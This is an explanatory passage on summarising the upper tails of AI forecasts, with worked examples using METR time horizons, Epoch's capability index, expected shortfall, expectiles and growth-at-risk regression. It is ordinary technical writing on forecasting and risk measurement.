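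### Ceilings

A scale that stops too early cuts off the tail. Suppose a set of tasks can't measure time horizons above 50 hours. The top two values in A and in B would all be recorded as "50 or more", making the two forecasts identical. Their medians would still be correct at 20 hours, because a ceiling affects only the quantiles above it. If the analyst entered 50 for the capped values, both means would be 27 hours, while the true means are 33 and 123.

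On benchmarks with a maximum score, a wide range of capabilities produces nearly the same score close to 0% or 100%, as Epoch AI notes. A forecast whose 90th percentile is a score of 99% may therefore cover both a slightly better model and a vastly better one. The extent of this problem depends on the benchmark, even among tests of the same skill. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, while the model's predecessor scored 78.5%. On ExploitGym, which tests the same skill, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, which leaves plenty of room to measure better models.

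Errors in a test's questions can keep the highest achievable score below 100%. On MMLU, a long-standing multiple-choice test of general knowledge, leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so models can't legitimately score much higher. Harder tests have errors too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

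Time horizons have no upper limit, but they are estimated from tasks of limited length. METR's older set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. With so few long tasks, there is little evidence about the best models. METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wider than the range from Cotra's 20th to 80th percentile for the whole year.

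Near the top of the task set, the result also depends heavily on the analyst's choices. METR's note on modelling assumptions tried several on Opus 4.6:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | From 12 hours to about 7 |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | From 12 hours to 9 |
| Treat all tasks over 8 hours as 8 hours long | 10–15% lower |

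The second row is odd, because a better record produces a lower time horizon. Without the occasional failures on very easy tasks, METR's formula fits a steeper curve, which falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

Errors in the task lengths probably also push up the top of the scale, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose length someone overestimated. METR estimates in a note that 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. According to the note, correcting for this bias might lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Most of these adjustments stay within METR's confidence intervals, and the note describes the choice of tasks as a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of formula.

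### Where the two scales stand

METR's November 2026 update raised the ceiling, and Faisal names GPT-6 Astra among the models that now reach a time horizon of about a working week. METR also tested the models on work that a computer can't mark. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A high quantile of the time horizon is therefore a forecast about tasks with checkable answers, and models may lag well behind it on research that depends on judgement.

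The ECI has no maximum, but it can rank new models only if someone keeps supplying harder benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

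The two scales agree only roughly. GPT-6 Astra is 16 ECI points above GPT-5, or 3.2 doublings at the original rate of five points per doubling. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's older tasks, so 3.2 doublings would put GPT-6 Astra at about 21 hours, half the working week that METR estimated. METR's estimates have an error of about a factor of two in each direction, so the gap could be noise. Alternatively, five points may no longer correspond to one doubling.

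An index for a particular field can rank models differently from the general index. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 164 and Fable 5.1 at 167, the reverse of their overall order. No increasing function can therefore convert the general index into the software one. A forecaster who cares about software engineering can't derive its 90th percentile from the one for general capability, and has to forecast it directly.

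## Expected shortfall: the average outcome beyond a quantile

Forecasts A and B have the same 90th percentile because a quantile ignores how far away the outcomes beyond it are. Expected shortfall is the average outcome within a stated share of the distribution, so it includes them. Finance researchers developed it for losses. The version for the top end, upper expected shortfall, is the average of all the quantiles above a level p, a definition that Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, write as

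ES = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ₚ¹ q(u) du,

where q(u) is the u-quantile. For the top fifth, p is 0.8. In both forecasts the quantile is 60 hours between levels 0.8 and 0.9. From there to level 1 it is 100 hours in A and 1,000 in B, so

top fifth of A = (0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 100) / 0.2 = 80 hours

top fifth of B = (0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 1,000) / 0.2 = 530 hours.

Averaging quantiles avoids an ambiguity that arises when averaging the largest outcomes directly. The top 15% of A contains all of the last value and half of the ninth, so the formula gives the ninth value half weight, for an average of about 87 hours. The 85th percentile is 60 hours, and averaging the outcomes beyond it would give 100 hours if the 60 is excluded and 80 if it is included.

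For arrival dates, the upper tail is the early end, so expected shortfall is the average of the earliest dates. This average can be finite even when the mean is infinite. A forecaster who gives equal chances to 2030, 2040, 2050, 2080 and "never" has an infinite mean wait, but the earliest two-fifths of that forecast average 2035. For a milestone that may be close, the average adds little to the quantile. The earliest tenth of Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder, for example, spans only ten months, so its average is within ten months of the quantile.

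### How far the average lies beyond the quantile

For capability and harm there may be no such limit, and the gap between the quantile and the average beyond it depends on how heavy the tail is. Take the quantity from the section on means that exceeds any value x above 1 with probability x^(−1/γ). Its u-quantile is (1 − u)^(−γ), and averaging this over all levels above p gives

ES = (1 − p)^(−γ) / (1 − γ) = q(p) / (1 − γ).

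The expected shortfall is therefore 1/(1 − γ) times the quantile at every level. This ratio is 1.33 when γ is 0.25, 2 when γ is 0.5 and 5 when γ is 0.8. For other distributions with the same tail index, the ratio approaches 1/(1 − γ) as p approaches 1.

The 75th percentile of the panel's cybercrime forecast is $93 billion. If losses beyond that amount follow a power law like the one above, the worst quarter of outcomes averages $124 billion with γ at 0.25, $186 billion at 0.5 and $465 billion at 0.8. A power law that passes through both the panel's median of $70 billion and its 75th percentile has a γ of about 0.41, which gives an average of $158 billion. But those two points are near the middle of the distribution, so they are weak evidence about its far end.

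Upper expected shortfall needs a finite mean, so γ has to be below 1. If a forecast gives any probability to an infinite time horizon, its upper expected shortfall is infinite at every level. It may also be infinite for losses from AI incidents.

### Adding risks together

Suppose two AI companies each have an 8% chance of causing a $10 billion loss. Each company's 90th percentile loss is zero, because the chance of no loss is 92%. A regulator who adds the two percentiles gets zero.

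If the losses are independent, the chance that neither happens is 0.92², or 84.6%, which is below 90%, so the 90th percentile of the total is $10 billion. For one company, the worst tenth consists of 8 percentage points of probability at $10 billion and 2 at zero, which average $8 billion. For the two together, it consists of 0.64 points at $20 billion and 9.36 at $10 billion, which average $10.6 billion. Unlike the 90th percentile, this average is lower for the total than the sum of the two companies' separate figures, $16 billion.

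| | 90th percentile | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two companies' separate figures | 0 | $16 billion |
| Total loss, if the losses are independent | $10 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Total loss, if both always happen together | 0 | $16 billion |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on the quantile. Linked losses are more dangerous because they carry an 8% chance of losing $20 billion at once, yet the 90th percentile falls back to zero. Expected shortfall correctly ranks the linked losses as riskier.

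Expected shortfall is a "coherent" risk measure, which means it meets four conditions. Doubling every loss doubles the figure, and adding a certain loss of $1 billion adds $1 billion to it. A risk whose loss is at least as large in every case never gets a lower figure. The fourth condition, subadditivity, is that the figure for a combined risk is never larger than the sum of the separate figures. Quantiles meet the first three conditions but can fail subadditivity, so the sum of the quantiles of separate risks is not a reliable upper limit on the quantile of the combined risk.

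In the example, the 99th percentile does not have this problem, because it is $10 billion for each company and also for the two independent companies together. Emmer and colleagues cite a result that, for independent losses with the same heavy-tailed distribution, very high quantiles are subadditive if γ is at most 1 but not if it is larger. In that setting, they fail to be subadditive only when expected shortfall is infinite. Emmer and colleagues conclude that the more serious fault of quantiles is that they don't measure the size of extreme losses. For capability forecasts, only that fault matters, because nobody needs to add up the time horizons of two AIs.

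### Why bank regulators changed their measure

Bankers call a quantile of losses Value-at-Risk. In January 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, replaced it with expected shortfall in the internal models that banks use to calculate the capital their trading requires. The committee wanted to capture "tail risk" and keep banks adequately capitalised during severe market stress. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *Revised market risk framework* (2017), weaknesses in the earlier rules had left banks with far too little capital against their trading positions before the 2008 financial crisis. The final version of the standard, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, keeps expected shortfall.

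The old rules used the 99th percentile, and the new ones use the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes. For normally distributed losses, the two measures are almost the same, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. For power-law losses with γ at 0.5, the new measure is 26% higher. The change therefore affects banks with heavy-tailed losses most.

Regulators still check the models mainly with quantiles. Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016) point out in *Multinomial VaR Backtests* that the required tests largely count the days on which losses exceed the 99th percentile.

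Critics object that an expected shortfall calculated from past losses can change a lot when a single observation is added. Emmer and colleagues reply that extreme values in finance and insurance are real events, and that insurers may measure large claims more accurately than small ones. This reply is weaker for AI capability, where the largest values are the least certain, as METR's wide confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 showed.

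### Can anyone score a tail average?

A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on the forecaster's number and the outcome. A summary is elicitable if there is a scoring rule whose expected penalty is lowest only at the summary's true value, for every distribution under consideration. Squared error does this for the mean, and pinball loss does it for a quantile. Gneiting (2009) proved in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that no scoring rule does it for expected shortfall.

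The proof mixes two forecasts that have the same expected shortfall. Here is a version with invented time horizons:

| Forecast | Outcomes in hours, with probabilities | Average of the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| C | 10 (80%), 20 (10%), 100 (10%) | 60 |
| D | 40 (80%), 60 (20%) | 60 |
| Equal mixture of C and D | 10 (40%), 20 (5%), 40 (40%), 60 (10%), 100 (5%) | 65 |

If a suitable scoring rule existed, reporting 60 would have the lowest expected penalty under both C and D. The expected penalty under the mixture is the average of those two, so 60 would also be the best report for the mixture. But the true value for the mixture is 65, so no such rule can exist.

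The figure rises because mixing changes which outcomes belong to the top fifth. The 20-hour outcome is in C's top fifth but not in the mixture's, where some of the 40-hour outcomes replace it. Similarly, if two experts on a panel forecast C and D, both would report 60, but their pooled distribution has an expected shortfall of 65. The pooled figure is never below the average of the experts' figures, so a panel that averages those figures may understate the tail.

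Some researchers see Gneiting's result as a strong reason against using expected shortfall. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) argues that without elicitability, comparing forecast errors can't show which of several forecasts is best. Ziegel's *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) showed that among measures that depend only on the distribution of losses, expectiles are the only ones that are both coherent and elicitable.

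In *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, Fissler and Ziegel (2015) proved that expected shortfall can be scored together with its quantile, though not alone, provided that the mean is finite and the quantile is unique. Similarly, variance is elicitable together with the mean but not alone.

Their result covers a whole family of scoring rules. One of them, rewritten for the upper tail of a quantity that is always positive, is

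penalty = ln e + z/e, where z = v + max(x − v, 0) / (1 − p).

Here v is the reported quantile, e the reported expected shortfall and x the outcome. The average of z is smallest when v is the p-quantile, and it then equals the expected shortfall. If the average of z is m, the expected penalty is ln e + m/e, which is lowest when e equals m. The penalty is then ln m + 1, so the forecaster also wants m to be as small as possible. The best report is therefore the true quantile and the true expected shortfall.

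Suppose two forecasters both put the 80th percentile at 40 hours, but one reports an expected shortfall of 80 hours and the other 530. Their expected penalties are:

| Reported expected shortfall | If A is correct | If B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 5.4 | 11.0 |
| 530 hours | 6.4 | 7.3 |

The accurate report has the lower average penalty in both cases. (Any v from 40 to 60 works equally well as the 80th percentile here, but only one e is best.) A single outcome can mislead, though. If the result is 100 hours, the penalty is 8.6 for the first forecaster and 6.9 for the second, even though 100 hours is possible in A and impossible in B.

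The score also judges the quantile and the tail average together. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) explain in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* that it has no separate part for expected shortfall. A forecaster with a much better quantile can therefore beat a rival whose tail average is closer to the truth. Emmer and colleagues suggest comparing the quantiles first, then treating the quantile as fixed and scoring the average beyond it by squared error. The second comparison is fair only if the forecasters use the same cut-off, since otherwise they are forecasting different averages.

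Elicitability matters for comparing forecasters, but checking whether one forecaster's numbers are consistent with the outcomes doesn't require it. Fissler and colleagues showed why this difference is important with 10,000 simulations of 250 days each. Each day's return came from a normal distribution whose mean changed daily. One forecaster knew that day's mean, and the other knew only the long-run distribution of returns.

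*Higher order elicitability* (Ziegel, 2017) gives the full results. A conventional check of expected shortfall passed the informed forecaster in 93.6% of runs and the uninformed one in 93.8%. It couldn't distinguish them because both were right about the risks given what they knew. A direct comparison using the joint score rejected the uninformed forecaster in 87% of runs and was inconclusive in the rest. AI forecasters rarely have 250 comparable outcomes, so in practice even a valid score may not separate them.

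### Four percentiles in place of an average

Many people who can give a 90th percentile would struggle to state the average of their top fifth. Emmer and colleagues propose approximating expected shortfall by the average of four quantiles. They intended this for checking banks' models, but a panel on AI could use it too. For the top fifth, the quantiles are the 80th, 85th, 90th and 95th percentiles:

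A: (40 + 60 + 60 + 100) / 4 = 65 hours

B: (40 + 60 + 60 + 1,000) / 4 = 290 hours.

The true values are 80 and 530. The approximation divides the top fifth into four equal slices and represents each by the quantile at its lower end. Since quantiles never fall as the level rises, the result can't be too high. In B, every outcome in the slice from the 90th to the 95th percentile is 1,000 hours, but the approximation uses 60. That error of 940 hours, divided by four, accounts for 235 of the missing 240 hours. The other 5 come from the lowest slice, where the approximation uses 40 instead of 60.

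Using the middle of each slice (the 82.5th, 87.5th, 92.5th and 97.5th percentiles) gives exactly 80 and 530, because neither forecast jumps within a slice. On a smooth, heavy tail, the midpoints also fall short. For power-law tails, the estimates as multiples of the 80th percentile are:

| γ | True expected shortfall | Lower ends of the slices | Midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.28 |
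| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.39 | 1.70 |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | 1.76 | 2.51 |

When γ is 0.25, the original formula gives a value 12% too low, which may be tolerable given how uncertain the percentiles are. When γ is 0.8, it gives only about a third of the true value. More percentiles would help, but few experts could meaningfully distinguish their 96th percentile from their 97th.

Percentiles have the advantage that a panel can check them by counting. If its percentiles are right, about 80% of outcomes should be at or below the 80th percentile, and about 5% should fall in each of the four bands above it. In simulations, Kratz and colleagues found that tests using four or more quantiles detected faulty models much better than tests using one.

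Counting the outcomes in the top band doesn't show how large they are, so Emmer and colleagues want someone to inspect the most extreme observations by hand. For a forecast of the top fifth, that band is everything beyond the 95th percentile, and it contributes 35% of the expected shortfall when γ is 0.25, half when γ is 0.5 and 76% when γ is 0.8. A panel that expects a heavy tail should therefore ask its experts directly what they expect to happen in the most extreme 5% of cases, and how large the outcome would be.

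## Expectiles: a tail summary that counts both frequency and size

Expected shortfall reflects the size of extreme outcomes, but no scoring rule can judge it on its own. Expectiles also reflect size, and they do have a scoring rule of their own. The economists Powell and Newey (1987), in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*, defined them by changing the penalty that produces a quantile. A forecaster names a number e and later pays a penalty that depends on the outcome x:

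penalty = τ × (x − e)² if x is above e

penalty = (1 − τ) × (e − x)² if x is at or below e.

The τ-expectile is the value e that minimizes the expected penalty. The penalty is pinball loss with the distances squared. When τ is 0.5, misses on both sides count equally and the expectile is the mean.

Squaring changes what the forecaster has to balance. If e rises by a tiny amount h, the square of a distance d changes by about 2dh. Each outcome above e then costs 2τh(x − e) less, and each outcome below costs 2(1 − τ)h(e − x) more. The expected penalty is lowest where these changes cancel out:

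τ × E[max(X − e, 0)] = (1 − τ) × E[max(e − X, 0)].

The average on the left is the expected overshoot, which counts outcomes below e as zero, and the average on the right is the expected undershoot. At level 0.9, the expected overshoot is one ninth of the expected undershoot. An expectile balances the probability on each side multiplied by the average distance from e on that side, while a quantile balances the probabilities alone.

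To find the 0.9 expectile of forecasts A and B, suppose first that it lies between the two highest values. Then one outcome is above e, and the nine below it add up to 230 hours. All ten are equally likely, so the probabilities cancel:

A: 9 × (100 − e) = 9e − 230, so 18e = 1,130 and e ≈ 62.8 hours

B: 9 × (1,000 − e) = 9e − 230, so 18e = 9,230 and e ≈ 512.8 hours.

Both answers are between 60 hours and the highest value, as assumed. The 90th percentile is 60 hours in both forecasts, but the expectile is about eight times as high in B as in A.

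The same algebra shows that an expectile is a weighted average. B's is (9 × 1,000 + 230) / 18, in which the outcome above the expectile counts nine times and the others once. It can therefore be calculated by starting from the mean, giving every value above it nine times the weight of the others, averaging again, and repeating until the average stops changing. For A, the successive averages are 33, 56.8, 61.9 and finally 62.8 hours.

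### An insurer's premium

When the outcome is a loss in dollars, an expectile can be read as an insurance premium. Bellini, Klar and colleagues point out in *Generalized quantiles as risk measures* (2014) that expectiles are a case of an older actuarial rule, which sets the premium so that the insurer is no better or worse off for taking on the risk. If the premium is e, the undershoot is the insurer's gain and the overshoot is its loss. An insurer that gives each dollar lost as much weight as nine dollars gained would charge the 0.9 expectile. For an AI company with an 8% chance of causing a $10 billion loss, that premium would be about $4.4 billion, compared with a mean loss of $0.8 billion.

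In *Assessing Value at Risk with CARE, the Conditional AutoRegressive Expectile Models*, Kuan, Yeh and Hsu describe an expectile as a reserve set aside to cover a loss. The reserve can fall short of the loss, or exceed it and leave some money idle. If the reserve is the 0.9 expectile, the expected shortage is 10% of the expected gap between the reserve and the loss, and the expected idle money is the other 90%.

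If a missing dollar costs nine times as much as an idle one, the reserve with the lowest expected cost is the 90th percentile, not the expectile, because that cost is proportional to pinball loss. The expectile is the reserve at which the expected cost of missing dollars equals the expected cost of idle ones. A regulator with a budget to minimise therefore has no obvious use for it, but an insurer negotiating a price might.

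### Why expectiles are unique

For the company above and a second one like it, the separate expectiles add up to $8.8 billion. The expectile of their total loss is about $6.5 billion if the losses are independent and $8.8 billion if they always happen together. Expectiles at levels of 0.5 and above are coherent, so the expectile of a combined loss is never more than the sum of the separate expectiles.

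They are also elicitable, because the squared penalty rewards an honest report. Ziegel's result that no other measure has both properties holds for measures that depend only on the distribution of losses, and the scoring rule has to work for a class of distributions that includes all those with just two possible outcomes. Any coherent and elicitable measure is then an expectile at a level of 0.5, which gives the mean, or higher. (Ziegel counts profits as positive, so the levels in the paper run from 0 to 0.5.)

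The proof uses the mixing argument that rules out expected shortfall. If two forecasts both balance at the same e, any mixture of them also balances there, because the mixture's expected overshoot and undershoot are averages of the originals. Ziegel then reasons in the other direction. Suppose a loss is high with probability p and low otherwise. A coherent measure of this risk has to be a weighted average of the two values. For mixtures to keep the same figure, the weight on the high value has to be

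p / (p + c(1 − p)),

where c is the same constant for every p. This is the formula for an expectile, and c is 1/9 at level 0.9.

Bellini and colleagues derive expectiles differently, starting from every summary that minimises a smooth penalty which gets steeper as the miss grows. The penalties for overshoots and undershoots can differ. Doubling all losses doubles the summary only if both penalties use the same power of the distance. If the summary must also be subadditive, that power must be two, and overshoots must get at least as much weight as undershoots.

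These results matter less for AI than for banking, since capability forecasts don't need coherence and expected shortfall can be scored together with its quantile. The expectile's scoring rule also needs many outcomes to be useful. Suppose B is correct, and one forecaster reports 62.8 hours while another reports 512.8. The second has the lower expected penalty, about 43,000 compared with 79,000. But the first does better in nine outcomes out of ten, and the second does better only when the result is 1,000 hours.

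### When the expectile overtakes the quantile

For heavy-tailed outcomes, there is a simple relation between the two measures at very high levels. Daouia, Girard and Stupfler (2015), in *Assessing coherent Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall with extreme expectiles*, show that as τ approaches 1,

τ-expectile / τ-quantile → (1/γ − 1)^(−γ),

where γ is the tail index and has to be between 0 and 1. The limit is below 1 when γ is less than 0.5 and above 1 when γ is more than 0.5.

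The turning point is 0.5 because the average overshoot and the average undershoot are about equal there. In a power-law tail, outcomes beyond a high value e exceed it by e × γ/(1 − γ) on average, which equals e when γ is 0.5. The average undershoot is also close to e, because most outcomes are far below e. The two distances therefore cancel out of the balance condition, leaving only the probabilities, which is the condition for a quantile. When γ is higher, the average overshoot is larger than the average undershoot, so e has to be further out than the quantile to restore the balance.

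The limit can be a poor guide at the levels forecasters actually use. For a quantity that is always at least 1 and follows a power law from there, the ratios of expectile to quantile are:

| γ | Level 0.9 | Level 0.99 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 3.19 | 3.08 | 3.03 |

At level 0.9, the expectile is above the quantile even when γ is 0.25, because the mean is still large relative to the quantile and raises the expectile. Daouia and colleagues derive a correction for this, which shrinks as the quantile grows.

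An expectile at a level above 0.5 is always below the expected shortfall at the same level, but not always below the quantile, as the table and forecast B both show. *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* (Fernandes, Henriques and Mendes, 2026) incorrectly says it is always below both.

### What a level of 0.9 means

An outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding its 90th percentile, but its chance of exceeding its 0.9 expectile depends on the distribution. Tables in Kuan and colleagues, reversed here for the upper tail, imply that this chance is 25% for a uniform distribution, 19.5% for a normal distribution and 14.5% for Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. *Expectile and quantile regression* (2015) attributes the dominance of quantiles to expectiles' lack of an intuitive meaning. It counts about 1,850 citations by late 2013 for the founding paper on quantile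 regression and about 100 for Powell and Newey's paper on expectiles.

Defenders of expectiles have two replies. *Bayesian Geoadditive Expectile Regression* (2013) argues that expectiles are probably no harder to interpret than a variance. That may be true, but few public reports quote a variance. The second reply is that an expectile can be converted into a quantile if the distribution is known. For example, the 99th percentile of a normal distribution is its expectile at a level of about 0.9986. The conversion is exact, but it depends on the shape of the tail, which AI forecasters know least about.

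Comparing a quantile and an expectile at the same level can be misleading, and *Expectile-based hydrological modelling for uncertainty estimation* (2022) cites advice against it. In a study of cryptocurrency returns, Fernandes and colleagues found that prediction intervals were 11% to 51% wider for the 1% quantile than for the 1% expectile, and 122% to 184% wider for expected shortfall. They conclude that expectiles measure tail risk more robustly. But the 1% expectile of a normal distribution is roughly its 4% quantile, where data are less scarce, so some of the advantage may come from estimating a less extreme point.

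### Sensitivity to one value or one forecaster

Kuan and colleagues tested how the measures respond to rare disasters. They simulated samples of 1,000 returns, in which each return had a 1% chance of coming from a separate distribution of catastrophic losses. As they made those losses more severe, the 5% quantile did not change, but the expectile and the tail average did, as a user who cares about the size of disasters would want.

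The same sensitivity is a weakness when the extreme value is a mistake or a wild guess. In forecast B, every hour added to the highest value adds half an hour to the 0.9 expectile, without limit. Bellini and colleagues prove that an expectile can change by at most τ/(1 − τ) times the average distance the outcomes move, which is nine times that distance at level 0.9. Changing A into B moves a tenth of the probability by 900 hours, or 90 hours on average, so the expectile could rise by up to 810 hours. It rises by 450. The bound limits the effect of small measurement errors, but a large error in one value can still change the expectile a lot.

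A single panellist can have a similar effect. Suppose nine experts hold forecast A, a tenth holds B, and the panel averages their distributions. The 90th percentile of the pooled distribution is still 60 hours, but the 0.9 expectile rises from 62.8 to 113 hours. If the tenth expert's highest value were 10,000 hours instead of 1,000, the expectile would be 863 hours. Expected shortfall has the same problem. A panel that publishes either measure should also publish the result without its most extreme member, so that readers can see how much the result depends on one person.

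An expectile also reacts to changes far from the tail. If the seven lowest values in A all fell to zero, its 0.9 expectile would drop from 62.8 to 56.9 hours, even though the top three values would not change. Conversely, changing A into B raises the 0.1 expectile from 18.3 to 34.4 hours, while the 10th percentile stays at 10. Fernandes and colleagues see this as an advantage because using all the data wastes less information. That argument is good for thousands of daily returns from one market but weaker for expert forecasts of AI, where a revised view of ordinary progress would change a figure that readers take to be about extreme progress.

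### Scales and outcomes that never happen

Changing hours to minutes multiplies an expectile by 60, as it should. But expectiles, like other averages, change if they are calculated in doublings and converted back to hours. The 0.9 expectile falls from 62.8 to 50.5 hours for A and from 512.8 to 148 hours for B. B's expectile is still higher, but by a factor of about three instead of eight.

An expectile also needs a finite mean. The expected squared penalty can be infinite when γ is 0.5 or more, but the balance condition still has one solution as long as γ is below 1. If a forecast gives any probability to an infinite time horizon, the expected overshoot is infinite for every finite e, so no finite e satisfies the condition. When γ is close to 1, the result depends heavily on its exact value. At high levels, the ratio of expectile to quantile is about 7 when γ is 0.9 and about 95 when γ is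 0.99.

Expectiles work less well for arrival dates than expected shortfall does. Early arrival corresponds to the upper tail, so the natural choice is a low level such as 0.1. But if a forecaster gives equal chances to 2030, 2040, 2050, 2080 and "never", no expectile is finite at any level, because every expectile depends on the infinite wait. Expected shortfall at the early end stays finite because it ignores the late outcomes. The forecaster could avoid the problem by averaging speeds, defined as one divided by the wait in years, with "never" counted as zero. The 0.9 expectile of speed then corresponds to a wait of about 5.5 years from 2026, but a different measure of speed would give a different date.

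### Risks that move together

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks, which would cost hospitals $10 billion. A severe wave, which has a 10% chance, would also cost banks $10 billion. The banks lose money only when the hospitals do, so neither loss ever offsets the other, and a measure of the combined risk should equal the sum of the separate figures.

| | Hospitals | Banks | Sum | Combined loss |
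|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the worst tenth | $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 0.9 expectile | $9 billion | $5 billion | $14 billion | $12.2 billion |

Expected shortfall passes this test, but the expectile gives a discount of $1.8 billion for diversification that doesn't exist. Expectiles add up correctly when one loss is a fixed multiple of the other, as with the two linked companies earlier. They can fail to add up when the losses share a cause but don't rise in proportion to each other, which is probably more common for AI incidents.

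Emmer and colleagues give this fault particular weight because it may keep expectiles from detecting concentrations of risk. They also find expectiles less intuitive than quantiles or expected shortfall. They judge expected shortfall the best of these measures in practice and find too little evidence to justify a general switch to expectiles, though expectiles may suit specific applications.

### Public report or technical appendix

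Researchers have applied expectiles to stock indices and river flows. *Expectile regression averaging method for probabilistic forecasting of electricity prices* (2024) applies them to power markets, and *Estimation of tail risk based on extreme expectiles* (Daouia, Girard and Stupfler, 2017) applies them to medical insurance claims and three large US investment banks. No published AI forecast appears to report an expectile.

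One likely reason is that AI forecasting panels ask for percentiles or for the probability of an event by a given date, and few experts could state an expectile directly. An analyst would have to calculate it from a fitted distribution, and the result would depend on the assumed tail shape. Financial researchers can estimate expectiles from long series of returns, but AI forecasters have no comparable series for arrival dates or catastrophic incidents.

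Expectiles therefore belong in a technical appendix, if anywhere. They could be useful there for comparing models that forecast the same kind of loss many times, such as monthly losses from AI-enabled fraud, because a single score would reflect both frequency and size. The appendix should state the level, the scale and the assumed tail. For capability and arrival dates, the case for expectiles is weak even in an appendix, because capability has no natural scale for averaging and many forecasters give some probability to "never".

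A public report can convey most of the same information by giving the expected overshoot beyond a fixed threshold. For a threshold of 60 hours, this is 4 hours in A and 94 in B, counting outcomes below the threshold as zero. The figure reflects both how often outcomes pass 60 hours and by how much. Because it is an ordinary mean, squared error can score it without a second measure, and a panel's pooled figure is the average of the experts' figures. It still needs a finite mean and a choice of scale, but readers can understand it without knowing what an expectile is.

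## Growth-at-risk: tying the tail to current conditions

Quantiles, expected shortfall and expectiles summarise an existing forecast distribution. Growth-at-risk produces one and updates its tails as conditions change. Economists use it to estimate how badly GDP could do over the next year, given how easily firms and households can borrow now. An AI version would estimate how fast capabilities could grow, given current investment, computing power or use of AI in research.

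### Quantile regression

Ordinary regression fits a line through the average outcome at each value of a predictor. Quantile regression fits a separate line for each quantile of interest. Let y be GDP growth in the next quarter and x an index that rises when credit becomes harder to get. The line for the p-quantile is

p-quantile of y = a + b × x,

and the analyst picks the a and b that give the lowest total pinball loss over all past quarters. At p = 0.05, about 5% of quarters end up below the line. The lines for other values of p can have different slopes.

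Here is an invented example with five quarters of normal credit (x = 0) and five of tight credit (x = 1):

| | Growth in the five quarters (%) | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal credit | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Tight credit | −7, −3, 0, 2, 5 | −7 | 0 | 5 | −0.6 |
| Slope of the line | | −8 | −3 | 0 | −3.6 |

Since x has only two values, each line joins the quantiles of the two groups. Tight credit lowers the bottom of the range by eight points and leaves the top where it was, but ordinary regression gives only a single slope of −3.6.

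In real data, the index almost never takes the same value twice. With a straight line, quarters of mildly tight credit also help estimate the tail under very tight credit. This is useful when crises are rare, but the estimate will be wrong if the true relationship is curved.

### From four quantiles to a distribution

The best-known application is *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2019), which predicts US GDP growth from current growth and the National Financial Conditions Index. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago computes this index from 105 measures of credit, debt and equity markets and banking, and higher values mean tighter conditions. An earlier working version (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2016) uses an index of economic activity instead of current growth. It covers 1973 to 2015, or 172 quarters, and forecasts growth one and four quarters ahead.

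For each quarter, the regressions give the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles of future growth. The authors then fit a skewed t-distribution to these. This is a bell-shaped curve that can lean to one side and have heavy tails. It has four parameters (for position, width, lean and heaviness of the tails), so four percentiles are just enough to determine it. The expected shortfall is the average outcome below the curve's 5th percentile, and the upper expected shortfall, which the authors call expected longrise, is the average above its 95th.

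Both averages cover outcomes beyond the outermost percentiles that the regressions estimated, so they depend on the assumed shape of the curve as well as on the data.

The main result is that the lower quantiles of future growth fall sharply when financial conditions tighten, while the upper quantiles stay fairly stable. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the whole predicted distribution was below its long-run position. Liberty Street Economics' *Vulnerable Growth* (2018), the authors' summary for general readers, adds that growth and financial conditions are largely uncorrelated in normal times, so the link between them comes from downturns.

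In mid-2006, the predicted distribution had about the same median as the long-run one but less risk on both sides. The financial crisis was beyond the four-quarter horizon, so this forecast wasn't exactly wrong, but it would have reassured policymakers while the causes of the crisis were building up.

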